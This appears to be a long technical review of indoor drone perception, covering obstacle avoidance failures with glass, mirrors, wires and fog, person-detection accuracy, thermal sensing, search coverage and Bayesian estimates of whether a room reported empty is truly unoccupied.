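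Suppose the camera first detects a wire 0.8 metres from the drone's centre. By the end of the latency, the propeller guard is 27 centimetres from the wire and the drone has not begun to slow. Braking over the remaining distance reduces its speed only to about 1.4 metres a second before it hits the wire. To stop in time, it would have to fly no faster than about 1.65 metres a second. At the R10's indoor maximum of 5 metres a second, the same latency and braking would give a stopping distance of 4.1 metres, which is longer than many bedrooms. These results also depend on the pilot not having chosen a mode that switches avoidance off.

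The drone has to detect an approaching person from farther away than a stationary obstacle. It takes 0.7 seconds to stop from 2 metres a second, and in that time someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres a second covers almost another metre. The distance at first detection therefore has to be about 1.9 metres plus the drone's radius and the person's. Skydio limits the R10's obstacle avoidance to stationary objects, so the pilot has to keep that distance from moving people.

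### Why some obstacles disappear

Glass lets most visible and infrared light through, so stereo cameras measure the distance to the furniture behind a pane, and a lidar pulse returns from the far wall or not at all. If the beam meets the glass almost head-on, some light bounces straight back. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (Hopkins, Murali and colleagues, 2025) describes a quadcopter weighing under 300 grams that uses these bright reflections to detect glass. Its software finds the reflection and spreads its depth across the empty region around it, so the pane appears in the map.

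A mirror gives a complete but false depth image. If the drone hovers one metre in front of a mirror and there is a wall two metres behind the drone, the reflected wall appears four metres ahead, so the cameras measure three metres of open space behind the mirror. Lidar can make the same mistake because its beam follows the same reflected path, so agreement between the two sensors does not prove that the space exists.

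Because wire mesh has a repeating pattern, the stereo software can match a strand in one image with its neighbour in the other. For the cameras in the earlier example, a mesh with 2-centimetre spacing at a distance of one metre repeats every 8 pixels. A match that is off by one strand changes the disparity from 20 pixels to 12 or 28 and places the mesh at 1.67 or 0.71 metres. Measurements also pass through the holes and mark the cubes behind the mesh as free.

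A wire may be too thin to register. At two metres, a 1-millimetre wire covers only a fifth of a pixel in that camera. If it runs parallel to the line between the two lenses, every point along it looks the same, so even a visible wire gives no reliable disparity. *Skyshield* (2025) compared sensors on a steel wire 0.86 millimetres thick and a kite string 0.33 millimetres thick. A stereo depth camera and a lidar missed both, and a 4K colour camera recorded only faint traces that background clutter easily hid. An event camera, whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of whole images, picked up both clearly. Radar can also detect metal wires. The drone in *Omnidirectional Solid-State mmWave Radar Perception for UAV Power Line Collision Avoidance* (2026) used it to detect and avoid wires 1.2 millimetres thick, but string and nylon cord reflect radio waves much less than metal does.

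Lidar can detect thicker wires. In *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a drone using lidar flew indoors at up to 2 metres a second and dodged over wires 10 millimetres thick, about three times as thick as a phone charger cable. An earlier study had found that a commercial drone with cameras failed to avoid wires of that thickness.

Matte black surfaces absorb the light that lidar and time-of-flight cameras send out, so little returns. Smoke scatters the light, so some returns too early and the map fills with false obstacles, while the real ones behind them become fainter. Velmurugan and colleagues compared an ultrasound sensor with a radar, a small lidar and a stereo depth camera, each facing an obstacle one metre away.

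| Obstacle | Ultrasound | Radar | Lidar | Depth camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in fog | Detected | Detected | Degraded | Failed |
| Glass, 3 mm thick | Detected | Detected | Failed | Failed |
| Plastic film, 0.02 mm thick | Detected | Failed | Failed | Degraded |
| Matte black sheet | Detected | Detected | Failed | Detected |

Ultrasound was the only sensor that detected everything, with an average error of about 11 centimetres across all the materials and conditions tested. But a test with an obstacle one metre away is weak evidence of performance in a corridor, and another lidar might have done better. An infrared projector can improve a depth camera's measurements of a blank wall but worsen its measurements of a transparent one. The depth camera in the test measured the plastic film more accurately with its projector off. Velmurugan and colleagues think that with the projector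 on, the software matched objects behind the film instead of the film itself.

Swinging doors are a problem for the drone's map more than for its sensors, because the map can be out of date. A door can close behind the drone after the software has marked the doorway as free, or swing into a space the cameras viewed a few seconds earlier. If a door 80 centimetres wide swings through 90 degrees in one second, its outer edge moves at about 1.3 metres a second, close to walking pace. The drone's downdraft may set a light door moving.

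### Flying in darkness and fog

Two research teams at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts have tested drones in conditions in which ordinary cameras fail. Both conducted their indoor flights in a netted space of 11 by 4.5 metres.

AsterNav, built by Singh and colleagues, uses a wide-lens infrared camera and a projector that covers the scene with dots. The lens focuses at half a metre, so dots on more distant surfaces blur, and a patterned mask in the lens gives the blur a distinctive shape at each distance. A neural network trained on 100,000 synthetic images estimates depth from these shapes 20 times a second. For a surface *Z* metres away, beyond the focus distance, the diameter of the blur is proportional to (*Z* − 0.5) / *Z*. It reaches half its maximum at one metre, three quarters at two metres and five sixths at three metres. Because the blur changes so little at longer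 distances, the system works only out to about two metres, where its average error is 17 centimetres. The drone in the earlier example could stop within that range at 2 metres a second but not at 4, when it would need 2.8 metres.

Velmurugan and colleagues' Saranga is a 460-gram quadcopter, 16 centimetres across, that avoids obstacles using only ultrasound. A foam shield blocks some of the propeller noise, and a neural network picks out echoes that persist across 32 successive measurements, or about 0.8 seconds. Two sensors sit side by side, and the difference in when they receive each echo gives the obstacle's direction.

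The table lists the indoor results. A run counts as a success if the drone completes the course without hitting an obstacle.

| System | Course | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| AsterNav | Boxes, near-total darkness | 14 of 15 |
| AsterNav | Matte black boxes and pipes and a 6 mm rope, near-total darkness | 14 of 15 |
| Saranga | Three translucent play tunnels, low light | 20 of 20 |
| Saranga | Boxes, dense fog | 18 of 20 |
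| Saranga | Seven thin poles | 17 of 21 |
| Saranga | Walls of transparent film | 17 of 22 |
| Saranga | Boxes, artificial snow | 15 of 20 |
| Saranga | Horizontal and vertical obstacles in low light, fog and snow | 16 of 22 |
| Saranga | Six mixed obstacles | 16 of 23 |

AsterNav also completed all 15 runs in a dark forest, which gives the published success rate of 43 in 45. Singh and colleagues left five faster forest runs, all successful, out of that total. In their results section, they attribute the two failures to badly tuned planner settings, but in their discussion they attribute them to unstable hovering caused by poor position estimates or strong wind. Both failures happened indoors, where strong wind is unlikely. Neither explanation involves the depth estimate, but the inconsistency leaves some doubt about whether it contributed. The flights also depended on a small lamp to light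 the floor for the drone's position-holding sensor, and even then the drone often drifted or would not start.

Saranga's failures are easier to connect to its sensor. Fog and snow had no measurable effect on the echoes, but the corners of boxes deflected sound away from the drone. The drone detected thin poles only within 40 centimetres, often too late to dodge. With the latency and braking in the earlier example, a drone the width of the R10 could stop within that distance only below about 0.9 metres a second. In Saranga's own tests on a sparse course, the success rate fell with speed, from 100 per cent at 1 metre a second to 82 per cent at 1.5 and 73 per cent at 2. After dodging a pole, the drone sometimes struck it with its rear, because the software kept no map of obstacles outside the sensors' view.

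Saranga's success rate with mixed obstacles depends on whether collisions with the net count as failures. Velmurugan and colleagues give a rate of 69.57 per cent, which fits 16 successes in 23 runs, but their text reports only five failures, not the seven this implies. When they compare Saranga with an older ultrasound method on the same course, they list 13 completed runs, three collisions with the net and seven crashes for Saranga. The published rate may therefore count the net collisions as successes. In a house, a wall would stand where the net was, and the rate would be 13 in 23, or 57 per cent. The older method completed the course once in 17 attempts, so Saranga is a large improvement either way.

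### Dodging things that move

AsterNav and Saranga both assume that obstacles stay still. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (Mandaokar and Rinner, 2026) tested moving obstacles by throwing balls at a radar-equipped drone. Radar suits this task because it can measure an object's approach speed from the first reflection, whereas a camera needs several images.

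The drone dodges sideways instead of braking. If *R* is the combined radius of drone and obstacle, *v* the closing speed, *t* the latency and *a* the sideways acceleration, the drone has to start its dodge while the obstacle is at least

*R* + *v* × (*t* + √(2*R*/*a*))

away. For a combined radius of 0.8 metres and an acceleration of 15 metres per second squared, a ball closing at 6 metres a second has to trigger the dodge at 2.84 metres or more, provided the software reacts to the first radar reading. The square root alone accounts for a third of a second, far longer than the 14 milliseconds the drone's computer needs for each reading. Faster processing would therefore gain little. Detecting the ball further away would gain much more.

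Mandaokar and Rinner first kept the drone stationary and threw balls 390 times, in light, darkness and smoke. Beyond one metre, the average detection rate was 87 per cent in light, 91 per cent in darkness and 80 per cent in smoke. The software issued an avoidance command for 89 per cent of all throws, but for only 70 per cent of tennis-ball throws in smoke. In flight, the drone avoided the ball all 20 times indoors, in light and darkness, and all 39 times outdoors in daylight. They did not fly it in smoke, because the motion-capture cameras that supplied its indoor position could not work there.

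These flights do not show that the drone could avoid a person in a corridor. To remove reflections from walls and furniture, the software ignores anything moving over the ground at less than 1 metre a second, and Mandaokar and Rinner say this also removes walking people. It would also remove someone standing in a doorway. Dodging sideways requires free space beside the drone, which is 52 centimetres wide. With the R10's default margin of 20 centimetres on each side, it would need an opening of 92 centimetres, wider than most interior doors.

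### Touching glass to test for it

Chen and colleagues accept that cameras will make mistakes about glass, so they let the drone check by touch. A neural network first marks regions of the colour image that look like glass. The pane gives no reliable depth, but its frame usually does, so the software fits a flat surface to the frame and treats it as a possible pane. If the planned path crosses that surface, the drone stops a metre in front of it and moves forward at 0.2 metres a second. Two soft 3.3-gram feelers on its nose bend on contact. The software then adds the pane to the map at the point of contact, and the drone backs away and plans a new route. If the drone travels a metre past the expected surface without contact, the software deletes the pane.

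The drone flew in three real settings. In the first, it touched a glass door frame and then flew over it. In a room divided by two fixed windows, it touched both, found no other way through and hovered. In the hardest setting, a sliding window was half open and the network marked both halves as glass. The drone touched the closed half, met nothing in the open half and flew through. Software that treated all marked surfaces as solid would have rejected this open route. These were single demonstrations, so they don't establish a success rate.

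In a simulation with ten destinations, a planner that avoided all suspected glass flew 288 metres in 282 seconds on average, while one that tested it by touch flew 160 metres in 223 seconds with about five contacts. A planner that detected glass only by bumping into it made about 36 contacts. The simulator supplied the glass detections, some deliberately false, so the comparison does not include panes that a real network would miss. The drone touches only what the camera has flagged, and it would fly into a missed pane at its normal speed. Touching is also slow. Covering a metre at 0.2 metres a second takes five seconds, and a false alarm takes ten, a noticeable share of the time a drone like the R10 has for each room.

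A network trained on a wide range of images may not recognise a transparent obstacle. *ClipRover* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that searches a cluttered workshop for a toy bear. Its software divides each camera image into six tiles and uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to compare each tile with phrases describing clear floors or blocked spaces. The robot moves towards the tiles that best match a clear floor. On one run, the model rated a water tank with transparent walls as open space because the inside was visible. The robot got stuck, turned on the spot to look for another direction and continued. The software also tended to rate blank walls as passable, particularly close up.

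The robot found the bear in 57 of 60 trials. Two trials failed because the robot travelled more than 100 metres, and the third because it jammed against a reflective metal tank. Neither the camera nor the lidar, which was there to stop the robot before a collision, had detected the tank. The mistake about the water tank was not counted as a failure, because the robot recovered and a trial counted as a success if it found the bear. A drone might not recover from the same mistake. ClipRover also takes a quarter of a second to process an image, and a drone flying at 2 metres a second would travel half a metre in that time.

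### Avoiding contact or surviving it

No sensor detects every obstacle, so a manufacturer can add sensors that fail in different circumstances or build a frame that survives collisions. The evidence for adding sensors is strongest when they work on different physical principles. Ultrasound detects glass that cameras and lidar miss, but another light-based sensor may miss it too. Each additional sensor also adds false alarms. If the planner stops for every obstacle that any sensor reports, some open doorways will look blocked, as the sliding window did.

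Either solution adds weight. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover rises roughly as weight to the power of 1.5, so adding 100 grams of lidar or cage to the 785-gram R10 would cut its flight time from 20 minutes to about 17. According to Singh and colleagues, lidar and radar systems often weigh a few hundred grams and draw tens of watts, which shortens the flight further. Ultrasound is much lighter, and Saranga's sensors use only 1.2 milliwatts. Velmurugan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that this low power use saves almost nothing on a drone that needs over 100 watts to hover. Chen and colleagues object that collision-tolerant frames add weight and complexity, shorten flights and make narrow spaces harder to pass through. A cage that adds 5 centimetres on every side would widen the R10 from 26 to 36 centimetres.

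A cage protects the aircraft more than its perception. A caged drone may survive a collision with a wire but still lose its position estimate. Gentle contact at low speed reduces that risk, which is one reason Chen and colleagues prefer feelers to a bumper. A drone can also combine sensors with physical protection. Saranga's foam shield, which its developers added to block noise, prevented serious crashes when the sensors missed thin branches.

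Avoidance makes a collision with an occupant less likely, and a cage reduces the harm if one happens. A cage keeps fingers and hair away from the propellers, but it does not remove the drone's momentum, and the cage's weight adds to the impact. Speed matters more than either avoidance or a cage. The R10 carries about 10 joules at 5 metres a second but only 0.4 joules at 1 metre a second. None of these experiments measured what a collision does to a person. With no common benchmark for avoidance, the developers each built their own courses, so their success rates can't be used to rank the approaches.

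Whether a drone should tolerate contact probably depends on the obstacle. A drone that moves slowly and can safely bump into things can deal with glass, curtains and cables that its sensors miss, and BRINC intends the LEMUR 2 to work this way. The same behaviour is unacceptable if the obstacle is someone asleep under a blanket. A depth estimate can't show whether someone is under a blanket, so a drone that pushes against things also needs a reliable way to detect people.

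## Finding people and judging whether a room is empty

The team can check the video when a drone's software detects a person, but when it detects nobody, the screen looks the same whether the room is empty or someone is lying behind the bed. The reliability of a negative result depends on which people the software misses and how much of the room the cameras have viewed.

### From image to report

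The detector takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its contents match the people in the training images. One person usually produces several overlapping boxes, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and discards the others. This step can also discard the box around a child in an adult's arms, because it overlaps the adult's box. The software then drops every box that scores below a threshold, and the remaining boxes are its detections. A score of 0.8 means an 80 per cent chance that the box contains a person only if the developer has adjusted the scores to match real outcomes.

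Tracking links detections across successive images. The software predicts where each box should appear next and matches it with the nearest new detection, so it doesn't count the same person again in every image. Some systems also wait for repeated detections before they report anyone. The simulated search robot in *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue* (2026) merges tentative detections by position and confirms a victim only after repeated evidence. Requiring repeated detections removes momentary errors, but it can also miss a person who is briefly visible through a half-open door.

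The software then places the person on the map. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entry in the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which a Pentagon research agency tests robots that find and assess casualties. Their outdoor drone extends a line from the camera through the centre of the detection box to the ground. It treats any detection within 2 metres of an earlier one as the same casualty.

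Both rules would cause errors indoors. If a camera 1.5 metres above the floor views someone on a bed half a metre high and 3 metres away, the line of sight through that person reaches the floor at 4.5 metres, which may be in the next room. The 2-metre rule could treat two people on either side of a partition wall as one. An indoor drone therefore needs a depth estimate for the person and a map that includes the walls. Even with both, an error in the drone's estimate of its own position can put the person in the wrong room.

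Shield AI's *Powered By Hivemind* claims that the Nova 2 detects people as it explores and marks them on two- and three-dimensional maps, but gives no error rates. On a drone without a detector, the pilot finds people by watching the video and can make the same mistakes.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share it misses. Precision is the share of its detections that are people. Suppose ten people appear in a set of images. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector marks ten boxes and eight contain people, so precision and recall are both 80 per cent. At 0.2, it marks 15 boxes and nine contain people, so recall rises to 90 per cent and precision falls to 60. Neither measure counts the empty images the detector correctly left unmarked, so they don't show how often an empty room sets off a false alarm.

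A rescue team may choose a low threshold, accepting many false alarms to avoid leaving a casualty behind. But a threshold chosen in one place can give different results in another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a widely used detector, YOLO11n, on aerial photographs of mountain searches. They set its threshold for a target number of false alarms at one location. At new locations, the same threshold produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. In their main run, raising the target from 0.5 to 1 false alarm per image increased recall only from 45 to 53 per cent.

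A second model on the ground rescored the 16 most promising image patches from each photograph. This raised recall from 45 to 54 per cent without increasing false alarms overall. Indoors, however, walls may weaken the radio link that carries the patches.

### Why detectors miss people the camera can see

Many training images show people upright, but casualties and sleepers lie down. For *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) recorded people standing, walking, sitting and lying down, indoors and outdoors, by day and at night, with lidar, a colour camera and a thermal camera. They trained ten detection methods on the recordings, then again without the people lying down. The table gives results for four of the methods. Scores are average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the detection threshold changes, and 100 is perfect.

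| Method | Sensors | Everyone | Lying people | Lying people, after training without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 53.4 | 23.8 | 0.1 |
| BEVFusion | Lidar, colour | 60.5 | 22.3 | 0.2 |
| Thermal PointPainting | Lidar, thermal | 52.2 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| PaintFusion | Lidar, colour, thermal | 65.4 | 18.4 | 0.2 |

Without people lying down in its training data, PaintFusion became almost useless for detecting people on the floor, but its overall score fell only from 65.4 to 62.4. A buyer who saw only that score would not learn of the failure.

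A detection counts only if its three-dimensional box and the true box share at least half of their combined volume, so the low scores do not mean that the detectors overlooked four lying people in five. If a lying person's box is 30 centimetres high, an error of just over 10 centimetres up or down makes the detection fail. Boxes of the wrong shape may also explain some of the sharp drop after retraining. With PaintFusion, the score was only 22.6 for standing people but 68 for walking people, although the two look much alike. The change after retraining is therefore better evidence than the absolute scores.

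These are also among the closest public measurements to indoor drone use, but the conditions differ. The sensors stood on a fixed rig, so the images have no blur from drone motion. The scores cover people 5 to 30 metres away, but many bedrooms are less than 5 metres across. They combine indoor and outdoor scenes and exclude people who were mostly hidden behind someone else. The test clips came from the same recordings as the training clips, with a gap of only one second between them, so the detectors had probably been trained on images of the same rooms.

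A drone near the ceiling views people from an unusual angle. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a standard detector on outdoor footage from raised cameras. The detector found 43 per cent of pedestrians in one scene and 26 per cent in another. In a nearly overhead view, it found 9 per cent, though that figure comes from only six frames. People also appear small in such footage, so the angle may not be the only cause of the misses. *GLIDE* (2025), a system of search drones and a ground vehicle, uses a detector retrained on top-down images because most commercial detectors learn from ordinary viewpoints.

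Darkness can stop a detector from finding anyone. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on artificially degraded outdoor drone photographs, using thresholds set on clear images. When the light was reduced to 4.5 per cent of its original level, about that of a dim dusk, none of the detectors found anyone. In 300 real night images, only 2 of 759 people were detected. Retraining on milder darkness raised recall by 6 to 19 percentage points on the artificial images but did not help on the real ones.

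The numbers do not apply to a bedroom, where people are closer and the drone has lamps. But lamps leave parts of a room dark, and a person there may not appear in the report. Loss of contrast also does not predict the miss rate well. In the same tests, one detector found 39 per cent of people through artificial smoke but 6 per cent through artificial dust that reduced contrast by almost the same amount.

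A person's size affects detection even at close range. In an image 640 pixels wide with a focal length of 400 pixels, a standing adult 1.7 metres tall is 170 pixels high at four metres. A child curled up to about 40 centimetres across spans 40 pixels at the same distance. In a thermal image 160 pixels wide, like the LEMUR 2's, the child would span only 10 pixels if the image covered the same angle. The blur from a turning drone, about 13 pixels in the earlier example, is as wide as an adult's face at four metres. Kramer and colleagues labelled people by pose but not by age, so their scores don't measure how well the methods find children.

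Many detectors also have trouble separating a still person from the background. Venkat and Anjali tested detectors on outdoor footage filmed from above. At a height of 117 metres, YOLO11n's 16 best candidates included a walking person in up to 92 per cent of frames. For a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, filmed from 30 to 117 metres, the figure was between 0 and 7.5 per cent across the detectors tested. The indoor equivalent may be someone asleep under a brown blanket, although the drone would be much closer.

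### What a thermal camera adds

A thermal camera needs no light, and it can reveal a still person whose clothes match the carpet. When Kramer and colleagues replaced colour images with thermal ones in one method, PointPainting, its overall score rose from 43.7 to 52.2. Using both gave 51.4, so adding a sensor does not always improve the score.

A thermal camera needs a line of sight to a warm surface. A wardrobe door blocks the radiation completely, and a thick blanket may leave only a faint warm patch. Window glass is opaque at these wavelengths, so the thermal camera can't detect a person behind a closed patio door, even though the colour camera can see them. In a very hot room, skin and walls can be nearly the same temperature, which reduces the contrast available to a detector that looks for warm bodies. Hughes and colleagues measured breathing with a thermal camera and found that it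 also worked best with a temperature difference, in their case at least 3 °C between the surroundings and the face and exhaled air.

The way the software combines detections from the thermal and visual cameras affects which errors it makes. Suppose each camera finds 80 per cent of people and the cameras' misses are independent. If the software reports a person when either camera detects one, recall is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 per cent, but the reports include both cameras' false alarms. If both cameras must detect the person, recall falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and most of the false alarms disappear. *Survey on Reconnaissance Autonomous Robotic Systems for Disaster Management* describes a compromise in which a warm region raises the score of a matching visual detection. In practice the misses are not independent, because an obstacle such as a sofa can hide a person from both cameras.

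### Reflections, posters, mannequins and warm objects

A mirror can cause a false alarm and a miss at the same time, because a reflected person appears to be behind the glass. If a mirrored wardrobe stands against a partition wall, the software may put the person in the next room and report the room they are actually in as empty.

A poster or a television picture can look like a person, but the software can reject it if depth measurements show a flat surface. A mannequin has the right depth but usually the wrong temperature. The DARPA Triage Challenge uses both actors and mannequins as casualties, and Hughes and colleagues distinguish between them with a separate model that answers questions about images. Radiators, pets and a bed that someone has just left can all cause thermal false alarms. Waiting for repeated detections doesn't help with any of these, because the same object can cause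 the same error in every image.

Real searches contain far more misleading objects than most test sets. Venkat and Anjali report that Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 video frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. The detector had achieved 84 per cent recall and 79 per cent precision on a standard set of mountain-search images. In the real search, it produced no useful leads, missed members of the search team and marked bushes, rocks and branches as people.

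### Mistaking a held object for a weapon

The software may detect a person correctly and still report the phone in their hand as a pistol. Identifying the object is a separate decision from detecting the person, often made by a different network, and needs its own test. An article on a Harvard website describes networks on Shield AI's Nova that were trained on images of ordnance, weapons and combatants, but it gives no error rate.

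A handheld object covers few pixels. At four metres, a 15-centimetre phone is 15 pixels long in the camera described above and a 20-centimetre pistol is 20, and fingers cover part of both. Weapon labels are also less reliable than the network's accuracy suggests, because most people in most buildings are unarmed. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people hold a weapon, and the software labels 90 per cent of armed people and 5 per cent of unarmed people as armed. It will report weapons on 18 armed people and 49 unarmed people, so only 27 per cent of its weapon reports will be correct. An officer who sees the label without the picture cannot tell which reports are correct.

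The software can also miss a weapon. A person with no weapon label may be unarmed, or may have a weapon in a pocket or in a hand that the camera could not see.

### Tests in smoke and with casualties

Shen, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Local Variance-Guided Adaptive Infrared–Thermal Sensor Fusion Framework for Human Target Detection*, combined near-infrared and thermal images from a simulated fire scene with dense smoke. Near-infrared cameras record reflected light just beyond the visible range. The method found 99.89 per cent of people, missing about four of 3,772.

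The researchers produced the 3,772 examples from 942 image pairs by adding three flipped or brightened versions of each, so the four misses may be one person in four versions. Nearly every image contains exactly one person, so the test hardly measures false alarms in empty rooms. The researchers also used the same images to help decide when to stop training. They did not use a drone, and the paper does not report a test in a different building. Even the near-infrared images alone gave a recall of 99.58 per cent, but the test does not show whether this is because the method works very well in smoke or because the images were easy.

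The DARPA competition comes closer to a real search, but its published scores measure how well robots assess casualties. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes trials with 20 casualties, constrained passages, fog and dust, in which aerial and ground robots earned points for correct findings about injuries. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) also reports scores for assessing casualties, in an open battlefield and a convoy ambush. Hughes and colleagues report accuracy for injuries but not the share of casualties their robots found.

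*HEROIC* (2026) simulates a person inside a collapsed building who is 30 to 55 per cent visible, with a chance of being missed that depends on distance. The survey of disaster robots cites field accuracies of 85 to 92 per cent for detecting "people or vehicles", but these figures combine two very different tasks and do not separate misses from false alarms.

No public study appears to measure how often a drone flying through furnished rooms finds the people in them, with separate results for people lying down, hidden or in smoke. The evidence for each of those conditions comes from outdoor flights, fixed sensors, ground robots or simulations.

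### Frames, people and rooms

Most of these studies count errors per image (frame), but a team needs to know about people and rooms. Suppose a drone takes 100 images of a bedroom with two people in it. It detects the person by the window in 90 images and the person behind the bed in none. Recall per frame is 45 per cent, because the drone made 90 of 200 possible detections. Recall per person is 50 per cent, because it found one of the two people. Accuracy for the room is 100 per cent, because the drone correctly reported it as occupied. That report is enough for police who need to know whether to expect anyone, but rescuers who need to find everyone would not learn about the person behind the bed.

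The number of false alarms changes even more between these counts. Venkat and Anjali's YOLO11n produced 0.14 false alarms per frame on aerial thermal images. At that rate, a drone that processed ten images a second would make 42 false detections during a 30-second visit to a room. The per-frame rate does not show whether these are 42 different errors or one radiator mistaken for a person in 42 images.

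Watching for longer may not make up for a weak detector, because its errors may not be independent from one frame to the next. *Reliable Quasi-Static Post-Fall Floor-Occupancy Detection Using Low-Cost Millimetre-Wave Radar* (2026) argues that it can for a fixed indoor radar that detects people on the floor. Detection was close to perfect in many trials, but in the worst one the radar registered the person in only 27 per cent of frames, or 40 per cent with improved processing. At 40 per cent, the chance of missing that person in ten frames in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent, if frames were independent.

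Frames from one viewpoint are not independent. Suppose half the people in a set of rooms are in plain view from the doorway, and the detector finds each of them in 80 per cent of frames. The other half are hidden behind furniture, and it never finds them. On average the detector finds 40 per cent of the people in each frame, but it still misses half of them after ten frames, or even a thousand.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, expect images after the first few to add almost no information if neither the camera nor the scene moves. Their robot learned how its detector's output depended on viewpoint and how strongly outputs from nearby viewpoints agreed. It then chose paths by weighing the information expected from each new position against the travel needed to reach it. In indoor trials, this improved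 its detection of doors and signs.

A new viewpoint can also expose a hidden person. Venkat and Anjali cite a drone that combined thermal images from many points along its path to blur out the leaves. It found 38 of 42 people hidden under forest canopy, with one false alert. Moving around a sofa indoors could give a similar gain, although combining views does not let a drone see through solid objects. Moving does not always help. In *Deep Active Perception for Object Detection using Navigation Proposals* (2023), which used objects such as cars, changing the viewpoint raised the detector's confidence in 67 per cent of test cases.

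### Measuring coverage

Software can estimate coverage from the map the drone uses to avoid obstacles. It marks every place large enough to hold a person, including spaces under beds and behind doors, and records which of them a camera has viewed. A place should count as viewed only if the camera had a clear line of sight, enough light and enough pixels for the detector to work. The navigation cameras may map a dark corner that the thermal camera never faced, so a complete obstacle map does not prove complete coverage. A bed causes a similar problem because the map marks its surface as solid even when a person is under the blanket.

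The share of floor area viewed can also be misleading. In a 12-square-metre bedroom, the strip behind the bed might occupy 1.2 square metres and the wardrobe 0.7. A drone that views everything else has covered 84 per cent of the floor. But if a frightened occupant is as likely to be in one of those two places as in the rest of the room, there is only a 50 per cent chance that the drone has viewed the occupant's location. A police team looking for someone who is hiding should give more weight to hiding places than a rescue team looking for someone who has collapsed.

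A search result also becomes unreliable if someone can walk from an unsearched room into a searched one behind the drone. The team then has to watch the doorway or search again.

Outdoors, researchers have combined coverage with recall to predict the outcome of a search. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) compared such a prediction with the detections from a drone flight, and both rose similarly over time. A comparable indoor test would need a coverage estimate that accounts for the spaces inside wardrobes and under blankets.

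### What a report of nobody is worth

Let *p* be the probability that a room is occupied before the drone enters. Coverage *c* is the probability that an occupant is somewhere the sensors have viewed well enough. Sensitivity *s* is the probability that the system reports an occupant in such a place at some point during the visit, and *f* is the probability of a false alarm in an empty room. The system finds an occupant with probability *cs*, so it misses one with probability 1 − *cs*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a room is occupied when the system reports nobody is

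P(occupied | no detection) = *p*(1 − *cs*) / [*p*(1 − *cs*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The values *p* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 are illustrative, not measured. With these values, 200 of 1,000 rooms are occupied. In 40 of those, the drone does not view the place where the occupant is, and in another 16 it views the right place but misses the person. The system gives a false alarm in 40 of the 800 empty rooms and reports nobody in the other 760. It therefore reports nobody in 816 rooms in total, of which 56 (about 7 per cent) are occupied.

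| Change to the example | Share of rooms reported empty that are occupied |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9% |
| Perfect sensitivity (*s* = 1) | 5.0% |
| Complete coverage (*c* = 1) | 2.6% |
| False alarms in 20% of empty rooms (*f* = 0.2) | 8.0% |
| Occupants hide, so half as many are in viewed places (*c* = 0.4) | 14.4% |
| Poor detection of lying people (*s* = 0.5) | 13.6% |
| Total failure in darkness (*s* = 0) | 20.8% |
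| Occupied rooms are rare (*p* = 0.05) | 1.5% |
| Half of all rooms are occupied (*p* = 0.5) | 22.8% |

In this example, complete coverage would help more than a perfect detector, because 40 of the 56 occupied rooms were missed through gaps in coverage. Having the pilot look behind the bed may therefore help more than improving the detector. The remaining risk also depends on how likely rooms were to be occupied before the search. With the same drone and software, it is 1.5 per cent in a building that is probably deserted and 23 per cent in one where half the rooms are occupied.

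The result for total failure is slightly above the 20 per cent starting probability, but a detector that provides no information should leave that probability unchanged. The error arises because the formula assumes that an occupied room never produces a false alarm when the system misses the occupant. If such rooms have false alarms as often as empty ones, *p*(1 − *cs*) should be multiplied by 1 − *f* in both places. The result for total failure is then exactly 20 per cent, and the result for the original example drops from 6.9 to 6.5 per cent.

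The formula also treats each room separately, which is wrong if the team knows that someone is inside the building. Suppose a witness saw a man enter a ten-room house and nobody has left. He is equally likely to have gone into any of the rooms and has stayed in the one he chose. One room's door is shut, so the drone searches the other nine. It has a 90 per cent chance of finding him when it searches the room he is in, and it reports nobody in any of the nine. The probability that he is in the closed room is then 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or 53 per cent, and the remaining 47 per cent is spread over the nine rooms reported as empty.

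## Detecting perception failure in flight, and what the drone and operator do next

A drone's report that a room is empty can be trusted only if its perception was working during the search. A runtime monitor checks during flight whether perception is still reliable, and a fallback is the action the drone takes when it isn't. The drone's perception of its position, obstacles and people often fails all at once, which makes both the monitor and the fallback harder to design.

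### One cause, several failures

Suppose that position estimation, obstacle detection and person detection each fail in 3.45 per cent of rooms. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together in 0.0345³ of rooms, or about one in 24,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of rooms are dark, and that each function fails independently in half the dark rooms and in 1 per cent of the others. Each function still fails in 3.45 per cent of rooms overall, but all three fail together in about one room in 160, about 150 times as often.

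Darkness can make several perception functions fail together, which is called common-cause failure. It hides the features that VIO tracks, the texture that stereo cameras match and the outlines that a detector recognises. Thick dust has much the same effect. A manufacturer therefore can't multiply the three separate failure rates to estimate how often all three functions fail together. It has to measure joint failures in the conditions that affect all of them.

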